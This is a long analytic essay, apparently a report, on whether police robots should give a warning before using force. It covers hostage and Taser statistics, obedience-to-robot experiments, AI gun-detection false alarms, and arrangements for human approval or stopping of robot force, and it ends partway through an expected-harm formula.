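Whether to wait during a siege depends partly on whether hostages are more likely to be executed by their captor or to die in a rescue attempt. The best figures concern kidnappings abroad. Loertscher and Milton collected cases of Western hostages for the Combating Terrorism Center's *Held Hostage* (2015), and Security Praxis' *Kidnapped by terrorists* gives their totals. Of 1,483 people kidnapped by militants, pirates and other groups, captors executed 110, another 11 died in captivity, and 12 died during rescue operations. Executions made up 83% of the deaths, and deaths during rescues 9%.

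That doesn't show that rescues are safe, because few hostages went through one. In *A grim choice*, Jenkins, an adviser at the RAND research institute, looked at 20 rescue attempts by American, British and other forces since 2001. They freed 30 hostages, and nine died. He estimates that a hostage has about a 25% chance of dying in a rescue attempt, and that captors will murder a hostage who is neither ransomed nor rescued more than 60% of the time.

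Those figures overstate the case for a rescue because Jenkins's 60% leaves out hostages freed by ransom, and nobody knows at the start of a kidnapping who they will be. In the larger count, captors executed 7% of all hostages. Jenkins (1976) had also found, in *Hostage Survival*, that captors executed only a small fraction. A rescue that carries a 25% risk makes sense when the captor is about to kill, but rarely before then.

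Kidnappers abroad also differ from a man in a bedroom with police outside. They can hide a hostage for months and sell her for money, whereas he can't get away and may not have wanted a hostage at all. There is no comparable count for domestic sieges, and individual cases give evidence both for and against delay. Johnson was killed by his captor, and Dawson by police bullets. The way police carry out a rescue can matter as much as when they begin it. About 130 hostages died in the Moscow theatre rescue, more than ten times the number who died in rescues among all 1,483 kidnapped Westerners.

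Waiting often helps while a captor isn't hurting anyone. In Sydney, 12 of the 18 hostages got out in four escapes during a siege of sixteen and a half hours, according to Coronial's *Lindt cafe findings and recommendations* (2017). In August 2025, a student at an elementary school in Fresno, California, pointed a handgun at the office staff. Riedman writes that the student surrendered during negotiations after a 30-minute standoff with police, and that the gun was a replica, so a machine built to act at once would have used force on a child who had no real gun.

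Waiting doesn't always help, even when a captor is holding his fire. Barnes doubted that "contain and negotiate" suits a terrorist who expects to die and thinks a long siege will publicise his cause. But his strongest criticism concerned the time after the gunman fired at 2.03 a.m. Waiting had given hostages chances to escape before that shot, but it then left those still in the café with a man who had started shooting.

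## Whether people obey a warning, and a warning from a machine

A warning justifies the delay of a few seconds mainly if enough people obey it. Nobody has measured how often armed people obey a police robot. The closest large dataset comes from human officers in England and Wales, who must file a report even when they draw an electric-shock weapon without firing it.

### Drawn but not fired

Officers in England and Wales reported using an electric-shock weapon, usually a Taser, 33,421 times in the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025). "Using" includes drawing the weapon, aiming it, putting its red laser dot on someone, or making it spark as a display. Of the 32,819 reports that gave the type of use, 30,262 (92%) involved no shock, the same share as the year before. Northamptonshire Police's *Taser Framework* (2026) lists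 777 Taser incidents in the year to March 2026, and officers fired in 56 of them (7%).

The gap is wider still for guns, which officers across England and Wales reported aiming 6,884 times and firing four times. Officers listed the other person's possession of a weapon as a factor in 82% of the reports involving firearms, and in 65% of those involving electric-shock weapons or baton rounds.

The 92% figure has no comparison group, so it cannot be taken as the success rate of a threat. Suppose 80 of every 100 people would have given up as soon as the police arrived. The threat of the Taser would then have changed the behavior of at most 12 of the remaining 20. Officers may also be more willing to draw a Taser on people they expect to back down.

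People who weren't shocked didn't necessarily surrender. The Home Office can't link an incident's outcome to a particular tactic, so some may have run away, and officers may have wrestled others to the ground. Each report covers one officer and one person. If three officers draw on the same man and one of them fires, that incident produces two reports without a shock and one with a shock, even though the threat failed. The share of incidents that end without a shock is therefore probably below 92%.

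The statistics also can't show how often a threat fails, because they keep only the most serious use in each report. If an officer aims a Taser and then fires it, only the firing is counted. The 2,557 reports of a shock therefore cover both people who ignored a red dot on their chest and people who never had a chance to see one.

Regardless of why people weren't shocked, a machine that gave a shock at the point where officers now draw would give nearly 13 shocks for every one officers give. That is a strong argument against immediate action in everyday police work, but it hardly applies to active shooters, who seldom surrender.

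### The words of the order

American officers usually must give an order before using force. Yet *Law and Orders* (Harmon, 2023) found that police departments give officers almost no guidance on how or when to do so, and that scholars rarely study police commands.

*Finding the path of least resistance* (2024), one of the larger studies, uses 438 body and dashboard camera recordings from two police agencies. Suspects were significantly more likely to comply when the officer had a positive manner or gave directions without threats. Threats and accusations made no significant difference. Suspects who were intoxicated, hostile or highly emotional complied less.

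But officers tend to threaten people who have already refused to do something, so threats would look useless in such recordings even if they sometimes worked. The researchers controlled for many features of the suspect and the situation, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Patrol officers also seldom meet anyone like the man in the bedroom. Still, the study gives designers no evidence that "or we will use force" makes people more likely to obey. Those words belong in the warning because the law and fairness call for them, and a calm, plain instruction should probably come first.

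Force Science Institute research described by Police1 found that officers gave clear commands in ordinary encounters and mostly got compliance. When they felt threatened, they used phrases such as "Knock it off" and "Don't be stupid", which leave the suspect to guess what the officer wants. The research can't separate the effect of wording on compliance from the effect of danger, because officers gave the vague commands in the worst encounters. A recorded order avoids the problem because the loudspeaker plays the same words however frightened the operator is, but an operator speaking live through the robot could still become vague.

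The death of Tyre Nichols after a traffic stop in Memphis in 2023 shows that spoken orders can go badly wrong. In *71 commands in 13 minutes*, Stein, Cardia and Reneau counted at least 71 commands in the available footage, about one every 11 seconds. Officers often shouted at the same time and contradicted one another, and some of their orders were impossible to obey. The officers escalated their use of force both when Nichols couldn't comply and when he did.

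Lexipol (2019), which trains American police, advises that only one officer should give commands, because switching attention between officers can confuse even a suspect who wants to comply. A talking robot adds another voice. If an officer at the window shouts "Don't move" while the robot plays "Put the gun down", a man holding a pistol can't obey both. The police need to decide beforehand who speaks, and the simplest arrangement is for the robot to give every order while the officers stay quiet.

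### People who don't obey and mean no harm

People may keep hold of a gun after a warning without meaning to defy the police. They may be deaf, drunk, asleep, wearing headphones or unable to understand the language. Someone in a mental health crisis may not believe the voice is real, especially if it comes from an unfamiliar machine. Some people freeze when terrified, and a child may not understand what the police want.

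People can also respond wrongly because they are startled. *Assessment of Compliance Commands on Suspect Reactivity and Officer Response*, a conference abstract, cites the case of a man holding a BB gun in a Walmart whom police startled and then shot. A person who hears a sudden voice tends to turn towards it, and if he is holding a gun, the gun may turn with him. A loudspeaker on a robot that has just come through the door could cause the same movement.

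These conditions are common among the people police use force on. Officers in England and Wales listed alcohol as a factor in 37% of their use-of-force reports and drugs in 31%. In 22%, the person had a mental health condition, by their own account or in the officer's judgement. The Home Office also counted nine reports in which officers drew, aimed or sparked an electric-shock weapon at a child under 11, though they shocked none of these children. These figures don't measure disobedience, but they suggest that designers can't treat impaired listeners as rare exceptions.

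Suppose a robot warns 100 people with guns, of whom 10 intend to shoot somebody. Eight of those 10 ignore the warning, and 30 of the other 90 fail to obey for innocent reasons. Of the 38 people who haven't complied, 30 do not intend to shoot anyone. The proportions would be very different if the robot were sent only to confirmed attacks. But in a mixed set of calls, failing to obey is weak evidence of danger unless the person also does something threatening, such as raising the gun.

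A lit sign or a second language would get the order through to some of the harmless people whom a louder repetition in English wouldn't reach.

### Robots that give orders

Experiments on whether people obey robots have mostly used dull or mildly inconvenient tasks. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Cormier and colleagues (2016) had a robot tell volunteers to keep going with tedious work. About half carried on even after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's physical form made no detectable difference. In an earlier experiment of this kind, people obeyed a human in charge significantly more than they obeyed a robot.

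The closest thing to a test of a robot guard took place in a public building in Sydney, with people who hadn't signed up for an experiment. Agrawal and Williams (2017), in *Robot authority and human obedience*, placed a robot with two arms and a low-pitched voice in front of one of two exits on Sunday afternoons. It told people to use the other exit, 30 metres away. In the first version, the robot held a sign saying that the exit behind it was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) obeyed. In the second, it had no sign, but it made itself taller and spread its arms if someone kept walking towards that exit. People rated this robot as more aggressive, and 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed it.

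With so few people, the drop from 78% to 60% could be chance. The missing sign may also explain it, since a written notice makes an order look official. The experiment doesn't prove that people obey a menacing robot less, but it gives no reason to build one. Among those who met the more aggressive version, how aggressive they found it didn't significantly affect whether they obeyed. The people who disobeyed tended to see the robot as less safe and less human-like.

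A sign also seems to have mattered in a simulated emergency where a robot guided people out of a building. All 26 participants followed the robot, including some whom it had earlier led by obviously roundabout routes. Several said they trusted it partly because of its lit sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT". The equivalent for a police machine is a large illuminated "POLICE" sign, which adds no delay because people can read it while the loudspeaker plays. The result also suggests that bystanders may follow a robot into danger if its directions are wrong.

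Manners have a large effect on how people judge a guard. In a series of online experiments, Americans looked at pictures or animations of a guard checking people at an office entrance. In the last experiment, 213 people saw the guard say either "Hello. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" or "Stop! Give me your bag for inspection." On a five-point scale, they rated the polite guard 4.25 for appropriate behaviour and the rude one 2.11. They also found the rude guard more intimidating, at 4.14 against 2.20. Whether the guard was a robot or a human made no significant difference. The participants were judging how a guard treated somebody else, so their ratings don't show whether they would be less likely to hand over their own bags to a rude guard.

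Other researchers have studied robots that warn people and then use less-lethal force, again by measuring how onlookers react. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 people a two-minute video of an autonomous guard robot at a checkpoint. The robot let two men through but didn't clear a third, who looked confused and came closer. It gave him a final warning, and when he tried to scan his badge again, it dazzled him with a strobe light. The researchers wrote the scene so that viewers couldn't be sure whether the man or the robot was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did.

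The man at the checkpoint was an actor following a script, so the video can't show whether a warning works, but it shows how a machine could punish the innocent non-compliance described above. The character understood that something was wrong with his badge and was trying to fix it, but the robot treated this as an advance.

*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) reports a similar video experiment with 320 viewers. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and what it said about its intentions. Its reliability affected how much viewers trusted it, and its stated intentions affected how trustworthy they thought it was. Viewers were more willing to see such a robot at a military site than in public places. *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust* relates the trust of another 316 viewers, who watched a robot use force, to their personality and their beliefs about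 machines. All three studies help to predict whether the public would accept such robots, but an armed man could obey a robot without trusting it.

Every experiment here uses ordinary volunteers or passers-by with little at stake. Someone who obeyed the robot in Sydney had to walk another 30 metres. A hostage-taker who obeys goes to prison, which should make him less willing to obey, but he also has much more to fear from refusing, which should make him more willing. So nobody can say with confidence whether the 60% or the 78% is too high or too low for him. A few armed people have talked to police through robots, as in Greensboro, but too few to estimate a compliance rate.

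### School shooters in virtual reality

If it is unclear whether an armed person will obey a machine, one alternative is to hinder him without needing his cooperation. McClurg and Wagner (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, tested this at Pennsylvania State University with 150 men who played a school shooter.

Each man wore a headset and moved through a virtual copy of Columbine High School by making a walking motion in his chair. A guide first showed him round, because real school shooters usually know the building. He then received a handgun and had five minutes from his first shot to shoot as many of the simulated students and staff as he could. When these figures noticed the attack, three-quarters hid and the rest tried to escape, and none fought back.

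Two robots, one on each floor, tried to interfere. An aggressive robot predicted where the man would be in five seconds and raced there to get in front of him. A passive one followed him at a distance of five metres. Some robots did nothing else. Others waved lighted arms, flashed a strobe and sounded a siren, and some of those also released a puff of smoke every second. The researchers aimed for 30 men in each condition. They dropped the two conditions that had passive robots without smoke because men in pilot tests rarely noticed those robots.

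| Robot's behaviour | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, with no lights, siren or smoke | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Aggressive, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |
| Passive, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |

The most disruptive robot cut the number of victims by 47% compared with no robot. Smoke seems to account for most of that reduction. Adding it to an aggressive robot that already had lights and a siren reduced the average number of victims from 29.2 to 18.8, a difference that stayed significant after McClurg and Wagner corrected for multiple comparisons. Adding only the lights and siren made no significant difference. We also can't be confident that a robot with lights and a siren was better than no robot, because a standard test on the published averages shows that a gap that size would occur by chance about one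 time in nine. Getting in front of the shooter instead of following him may have helped, but that difference wasn't significant either.

McClurg and Wagner suggest that smoke, lights and noise together overloaded the men's senses and kept breaking their concentration. Their records of where the men looked point to a simpler explanation, that the smoke stopped the men from seeing people to shoot. Smoke reduced the number of victims without drawing more glances at the aggressive robot, while the lights and siren drew more glances but did not clearly reduce the number of victims. If the simpler explanation is right, a louder siren or a brighter strobe, like those on the Campus Guardian Angel drones, may achieve little.

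The 47% figure is less reliable than the effect of smoke. The paper says in one place that the men who faced no robot came from an earlier study, and in another that they were part of this one. If they came from the earlier study, the two groups may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with robots. The comparison between smoke and no smoke avoids this problem because the men were assigned to robots at random.

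The simulated robots were also better than real ones would be. Cameras always gave them the shooter's location, and their sensors and motors never failed or lagged. The researchers leave two issues for later work. A shooter might learn to ignore a robot or destroy it, and smoke that blocks the shooter's view might also slow students' escape by hiding the exit.

When no robot was present, the men shot someone about every eight and a half seconds, which matches the worst real attacks and is far faster than a typical one. McClurg and Wagner cite earlier work in which role-players resembled real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims, but a volunteer in a swivel chair isn't risking his life. He also had instructions to keep shooting. Like the students whom Blair told to fire at officers, he couldn't choose to stop, and the robot never gave him an order that might have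 persuaded him to. The experiment therefore can't show whether disruption works better than a warning.

The experiment suggests that police needn't always choose between talking and injuring someone. A robot could release smoke on arrival and play the order to surrender at the same time. If smoke slowed a real attack as much as it slowed the one in the experiment, from a victim every 8.5 seconds to one every 16, a six-second pause for the order would lead to about 0.4 more victims on average instead of 0.7. The siren should stay off during the order, and it had no clear benefit in the experiment. A mistake with smoke would also do less harm than one with pepper gel, since an armed parent in the corridor would lose sight of the attacker but wouldn't be blinded.

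Smoke works much better in a corridor than in the bedroom. A man with a hostage at arm's length doesn't need to see across the room to shoot her, and a sudden cloud might panic him into doing it. The smoke would also hide his hands from the robot's camera, so the operator might not be able to tell if he obeyed the order and put the pistol down.

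## Whether the threat can be recognised and checked in time

A police robot can choose sensibly between warning a man and spraying him only if its software, or the person watching, has assessed the scene correctly. Identifying someone as an armed attacker requires four judgements: the object is a weapon, this person is holding it, he is the attacker and not a hostage or a plain-clothes officer, and he is about to hurt somebody. Any one of these can be wrong even when the others are right.

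Suppose the woman in the bedroom grabs the pistol and points it at the man who has been threatening her. The software correctly detects a real gun in her hand. A robot that sprays whoever is holding the gun would blind the hostage and give her captor a chance to take it back.

Small error rates also build up. If the software has to make four judgements about a scene, and is right 95% of the time on each one given that it was right on the ones before, it gets the whole scene right only 81% of the time.

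### What the software looks for

Weapon-detection software mostly tries to establish whether a weapon is present. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a system that runs five detectors on the same video. The weapon detector puts pistols, rifles, knives and baseball bats into a single class, because its designers thought the presence of a weapon matters more in surveillance than its type. That is enough for an alarm, but a robot deciding whether to use force would need to know the type, since a man with a bat can't hurt someone across the room.

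The same system recognises the faces of people on file and checks whether each is allowed in that area. A police department could add its own officers, which might stop a robot from treating a plain-clothes officer as the gunman if the officer was facing the camera. Face recognition couldn't tell a captor from a hostage if neither was on file. Another detector sorts two-second clips into normal behaviour, fighting and vandalism with 94% accuracy, but it has no class for aiming a gun at somebody. The system displays all these results on one picture, and a person has to work out who is holding the gun.

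ZeroEyes, one of the main American suppliers of commercial gun-detection software, looks for guns and people with guns, and forwards those images to human reviewers, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

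General-purpose AI models can now describe what is happening in a picture, so a vendor could use one to identify the captor. Before relying on it, police would need test results showing how well it distinguishes the captor from hostages and plain-clothes officers. They would also need to know how well it judges whether harm is about to happen, which is the judgement Human Rights Watch most doubts a machine can make.

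Software can reduce false alarms by waiting. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector raises an alarm only if the weapon persists over several video frames. In their fire and smoke detector, the same technique helped to reduce false alarms from 13 of 25 harmless clips to one, while still catching 23 of 24 real fires. But at 30 frames a second, waiting ten frames takes a third of a second, nearly as long as the students in Blair's experiment needed to raise a gun and fire. Waiting also doesn't help if the software misreads an object in every frame, as it probably would with a good replica pistol. Dumitru and Spînu's number-plate reader took a vote across frames and still failed on plates that it misread almost every time.

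### Why most alarms are false

Dumitru and Spînu's detector found about 90% of the weapons in its test pictures, and 94% of the weapons it reported were real. But about 80% of the test pictures contained a weapon. In a school, almost nobody is holding one, so the share of alarms that are real would be lower than 94%.

The share depends on three numbers:

real alarms ÷ all alarms = (guns × detection rate) ÷ (guns × detection rate + harmless people × false-alarm rate)

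Suppose a school district's cameras see 100,000 people a day, one of whom is holding a gun. If the software detects 90% of guns and wrongly flags one harmless person in 1,000, it will produce an average of 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. Even if engineers cut the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000, there would be about ten false alarms a day, and about 11 in 12 alarms would be false. Most districts would also see a gun far less often than once a day. If one appeared every hundred days, at the original error rate, only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real.

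Records from Baltimore County, Maryland, look much like the example. Its schools use software from Omnilert, another large supplier. The Banner, citing the state's inspector general for education, reports that the software has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required them to call the police. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, four students suing the district describe this as more than 99% false positives. The inspector general's figure doesn't quite show that, because an alert can correctly identify a school police officer's pistol and still need no response.

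The students' lawyer puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. With the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, each camera would produce a false positive about once every two years. The people receiving the alerts would therefore face a dozen false ones a day even though any single camera would seem extremely reliable.

An alarm is much more likely to be real when a robot has been sent to a reported gunman, because somebody has already seen something alarming. Suppose police send it to 1,000 such reports, half of the people really have guns, and the software flags 450 of those 500. The other 500 people are holding things that have already fooled a caller, such as the replica rifles in Redmond. The same shape can mislead both the caller and the software, so their errors aren't independent. If one in five of those objects fools the software too, it produces 100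 false alarms alongside the 450 real ones, and 18% of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of them, almost every alarm would be real.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun, and about 20 minutes later police ordered the four teenagers to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them.

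The people who reviewed the alert reached opposite conclusions. Omnilert told CBS News (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*) that the image its staff received closely resembled a gun and that they verified and forwarded it within seconds. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7.04 p.m., and by 7.06 two school safety officials and a police officer who works with them had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7.23. CBS News puts the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the inspector general's findings both put it before.

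The principal said she hadn't noticed the cancellation. She had opened the alert in a text message, played the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the lawsuit, filed in November 2026, alleges that the officers who went to the school also had the picture and didn't review it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on this allegation.

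Three people recognised the mistake within two minutes, but their correction did not stop the police. Omnilert now says "a canceled alert must stay canceled". In this case, cancelling the alert closed it in the software, but everyone else could still act on it because the district sent principals the notices only for awareness.

The complaint says the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, as IBTimes UK reports in *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Such a score usually reflects how closely an image resembles the guns in the training pictures and takes no account of how rare guns are, though a reader could easily take it as a 90% chance of a gun. Fewer than one alert in 100 in the county needed the police, so that reading could be correct only if highly rated alerts were far more reliable than the rest.

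The inspector general also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly past his fingers. Omnilert had said the lighting on the bag caused the alarm. A reviewer who sees only "gun" and a percentage has to guess which feature to check. Human Rights Watch warns that operators who don't understand why a system chose a target may be unable to correct it before it uses force.

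All four teenagers are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race. That rules out only the direct use of race. Software can still make more mistakes with dark-skinned people if its training images included too few of them. Comparing its error rates between groups would show whether it does.

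### A missed gun in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student walked into the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville with a pistol. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded at least one other student and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's software, which didn't react to his gun.

The school district and Omnilert give different reasons why the software did not detect the gun. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that, in the district's view, the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert told WPLN News that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which was pointing at another part of the room. The company also understood that he had kept the gun hidden until he started shooting. Either way, the software produced no alert,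 so the human reviewers had nothing to check. A wounded student has sued Omnilert.

A well-placed camera might not have helped much, because the Nashville gunman had finished his attack in 17 seconds. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Musa that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and in most cases starts an emergency response in under 20 seconds.

After the shooting, the cafeteria camera did raise an alert when police officers came in with their guns drawn. Omnilert cites this as proof that the software was working, which is correct if it is judged only as an alarm. But the software had detected the officers' guns and not the attacker's, so a robot that used the same detector and sprayed anyone holding a gun would have sprayed the officers.

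### Reviewers who agree with the software

In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, locked down after ZeroEyes flagged a man in camouflage pointing a rifle down a hallway. An officer searched the classrooms and found a student with a clarinet in the band room, dressed as a soldier for a Christmas dress-up day. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that trained ZeroEyes employees review alerts before they go out. The company hires reviewers with military or police experience, and its co-founder Sam Alaimo calls them very good at identifying guns.

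Alaimo denied that the company had made an error, saying that the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle and that it was better to send police than not. That is a reasonable policy for an alarm, because a needless visit frightens people but a missed gunman may kill them. The balance is different when the next step is pepper gel, and police who connect a robot to an existing alarm would be using a threshold that the vendor set for sending a patrol car.

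Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer who learns that a computer has detected a gun, and who thinks seconds may be critical, will lean towards calling it a gun. ZeroEyes' procedure may strengthen this tendency. The company told Undark that its reviewers' screens stay blank until the software detects a gun, which protects the privacy of everyone else. But this means that reviewers know the software has flagged a gun before they look at the image, and they can't have seen a student take a clarinet out of its case a minute earlier.

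Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people defer to a machine in a simulated drone attack. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one picture had been marked and decide whether to kill. A robot agreed or disagreed with each decision at random, and participants could then change it. They reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with. The first experiment had 135 participants and the second 423, according to the Houston Herald.

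The University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, reports that participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices only about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and most seemed to take the decisions seriously. They trusted the robot equally whether they saw it in the room or on a screen, but trusted the most human-like of the virtual robots modestly more than the least human-like.

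Many designers would try to prevent this by asking the operator for a judgement before showing the machine's. Holbrook's participants made their own choice first and still deferred to the robot. They were probably easier to sway than a police operator would be, because they were relying on memory, whereas an operator can look again at the man's hands. They also weren't told whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing.

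An operator in Baltimore County would soon have discovered that the software raises false alerts. Amanda Klinger, who works on school safety, warned in The Washington Post of "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alerts seriously after too many false ones. The same operator could therefore trust the software too much in the first month and too little by the sixth, without looking carefully at the picture in either case.

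*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, found much less deference. No participant with a robot adviser described following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants were reporting their own reasons, which may not match what influenced them. The finding is also compatible with Holbrook's, because someone can distrust a computer's moral judgment and still trust its description of a scene. Police reviewing an alert are mostly judging what they can see, so Holbrook's result is more worrying for them.

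Warning operators about the software's mistakes may help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. Their three experiments were set in medicine, so they don't show whether the effect holds when an operator has five seconds to respond to a man with a pistol.

### The warning as a test

If neither the software nor the reviewer can be relied on to spot a mistake, the person in front of the robot may be able to expose it. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which people are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns, in an abandoned building. A passer-by reports trespassers, and police send in a drone. The drone sees a woman shoot a man with a replica rifle and stops her with a Taser.

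Even a stricter rule like Campus Guardian Angel's, which reserves force for someone who is shooting people, would have allowed the Taser to be used on her, because on camera she appeared to be shooting people. Police officers make similar mistakes. Colledanchise cites Swedish officers who killed a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and an American officer who fired at an autistic man he believed was holding his therapist hostage.

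A shout of "Police, put your guns down" would probably have ended the game. The players would have lowered their rifles or called out that they were toys, and the man who had been "shot" might have stood up. A real attacker would be unlikely to do any of this, so the response helps distinguish a game from an attack. A drone needs a microphone to hear an explanation, and software or a person has to take it into account before the waiting period ends.

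A warning is a good way to find out that force is unnecessary but a poor way to find out that it is justified, because obeying is stronger evidence than disobeying. In the earlier example of 100 people with guns, only two of the 62 who obeyed intended to shoot somebody, so obeying cut the chance of danger from 10% to about 3%. Among the 38 who didn't obey, the chance rose only to 21%.

The wording affects how well the test works. A boy holding a bag of crisps cannot obey "Drop the gun". He may look round to see who has one, or reach into a pocket to show that it holds only a phone, and either movement could look like defiance or a draw. Both he and a gunman could obey "Put down whatever is in your hands and keep them open". At Kenwood the teenagers knelt when officers told them to, and a search found no gun. An officer reportedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have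 been a real problem". A frightened teenager might naturally run, and the remark suggests that this would have counted against him.

Someone who disobeys a warning to drop a weapon may not be a threat. A plain-clothes officer aiming at the gunman shouldn't put down his pistol when the robot orders him to. A hostage who has just seized the gun has an even better reason to keep it. An airsoft player may think the voice is part of the game. To identify these people, the robot would need another check, such as a radio call to ask whether any officer is in the room.

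A gunman can also pass the test by shouting that he is a police officer, laying down one pistol while keeping another, or making a hostage hold an empty gun and stand by the window. This gains him some time if the robot keeps watching him and officers still approach from behind cover, but someone may die if the software marks him as harmless and the robot moves on to the next room.

A warning is useful as a test only when the person's response could change what happens next. If police have watched a man shoot two people at close range and can still see him, they will learn little more from his response.

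### Approval, stopping and advance permission

Police could keep a person involved by having them approve each use of force, giving them the power to stop it, or having them authorise it beforehand for defined conditions. These arrangements delay force by different amounts and work differently if the robot loses its connection, which could easily happen because of thick walls or a failed radio.

| Arrangement | Delay before force | If the link fails |
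|---|---|---|
| Approval before force | As long as the person takes to look and decide | The machine can't use force |
| Power to stop | None, unless the designer adds a pause | Force goes ahead and nobody can stop it, unless the machine treats a lost link as an order to stop |
| Permission in advance | None at that moment | The machine can still use force under the agreed conditions until the permission expires |

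Approval takes a few seconds at best. ZeroEyes' whole process, from capturing the image through human review to alerting police, reportedly takes less than five seconds. The officials in Baltimore County took between one and two minutes, though they weren't waiting at a screen for requests from a robot. They only had to decide whether the object was a gun, whereas someone approving force has to make all four judgements. A person who needs five seconds to judge the object may need ten to judge the whole scene.

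A warning can play while the operator decides. It would take up only a few seconds of a two-minute approval, so in those cases the delay comes from the approval.

If a robot needs a human operator's approval to spray someone, it can't spray anyone when the communication link fails. This protects a boy whose snack bag is mistaken for a weapon, but it also prevents the robot from using its spray to help a hostage. The robot can still be useful during the failure if its designers allow it to either keep playing the order to surrender or release something harmless.

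The power to stop the system means little unless the operator has time to use it. If the software released the gel immediately, the gel would reach a nearby man in less time than the officers in Tempe needed to interpret a few rows of lights. An operator with a stop button would see the mistake only after the gel had hit the man, so the system would in practice be fully autonomous despite the nominal supervision.

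A warning interval solves much of this problem. If the robot announces itself and waits six seconds, the operator has time to see how the man responds and to stop the robot. This may be the strongest practical reason for a supervised system to warn first. A silent pause would give the operator the same amount of time, but the operator would not see how the man responds to a warning.

In the Kenwood case, the three officials cancelled the alert, but police came anyway because another person acted on the original alert. On a robot, a stop command should therefore lock the weapon itself, and anyone who wants to unlock it should first have to see who gave the command and why.

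Designers can make a supervised robot safer during a lost connection by letting it use force only while it receives a steady signal from the operator. If the signal is lost, the robot stops, as a robot that needs approval would, and the hostage again has no protection. A captor who knew this would also have a reason to jam the radio. If the robot is instead designed to carry on alone, the operator can't check its actions at a time when nobody can see what is happening.

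If the link fails, permission in advance is the only one of these arrangements that can protect the hostage without leaving every judgement to software. In the earlier example, the commander who authorised force for two minutes had already decided that the gun looked real, that the man was the captor and that putting the gun to the woman's head would justify force. The software only had to track him and recognise that movement.

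If the man steps behind a wardrobe and someone else steps out, the software may attach the permission to the wrong person, so the permission should lapse whenever the camera loses sight of him. It should also lapse if the gun changes hands, because the robot could otherwise spray the woman who had taken it from him. Within two minutes, officers could enter the room, or the man could start surrendering in a way the commander hadn't foreseen. A shorter permission lowers these risks but is more likely to run out while the hostage still needs protection.

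The Campus Guardian Angel drones don't fully fit any of these arrangements, because people fly them and trigger the force. Police1 reports that the company's policy is not to wait for police approval in an emergency. Schools would call in the drones only for an emergency, so the police would have little say. They would have a real decision only if they answered before the pilots were ready to act, which by the company's own targets could be 15 seconds after the alarm. A sheriff who wants more control would have to agree the conditions with the company before any alarm. The pilots are in Texas, so if the connection to a Florida school failed, nobody would be there to apply those conditions or trigger the gel.

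## When a warning is worth its delay

A warning takes time and may provoke an attack, but it may also bring a surrender or expose a mistake. Whoever programs a police robot has to weigh these effects, and the simplest way is to add up the expected harm. The formula below is only an illustration. Nobody has measured most of its inputs for police robots, so a police department can't use it to decide what to do, but it shows which inputs the answer depends on.

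### Adding up the harm

The unit of harm is one innocent person shot.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the person is a real threat |
| T | Warning interval, in seconds |
| h | Expected victims per second while a real threat is free to act |
| a | Provocation risk, the chance that the warning makes a real threat attack |
| k | Victims if that happens |
| c | Chance that a real threat surrenders when warned |
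| S | Harm that force does to a real threat |
| r | Chance that the warning exposes a mistake |
| N | Harm that force does to a person who is no threat |

If the robot acts at once, it uses force on everybody, and the expected harm is:

pS + (1 − p)N

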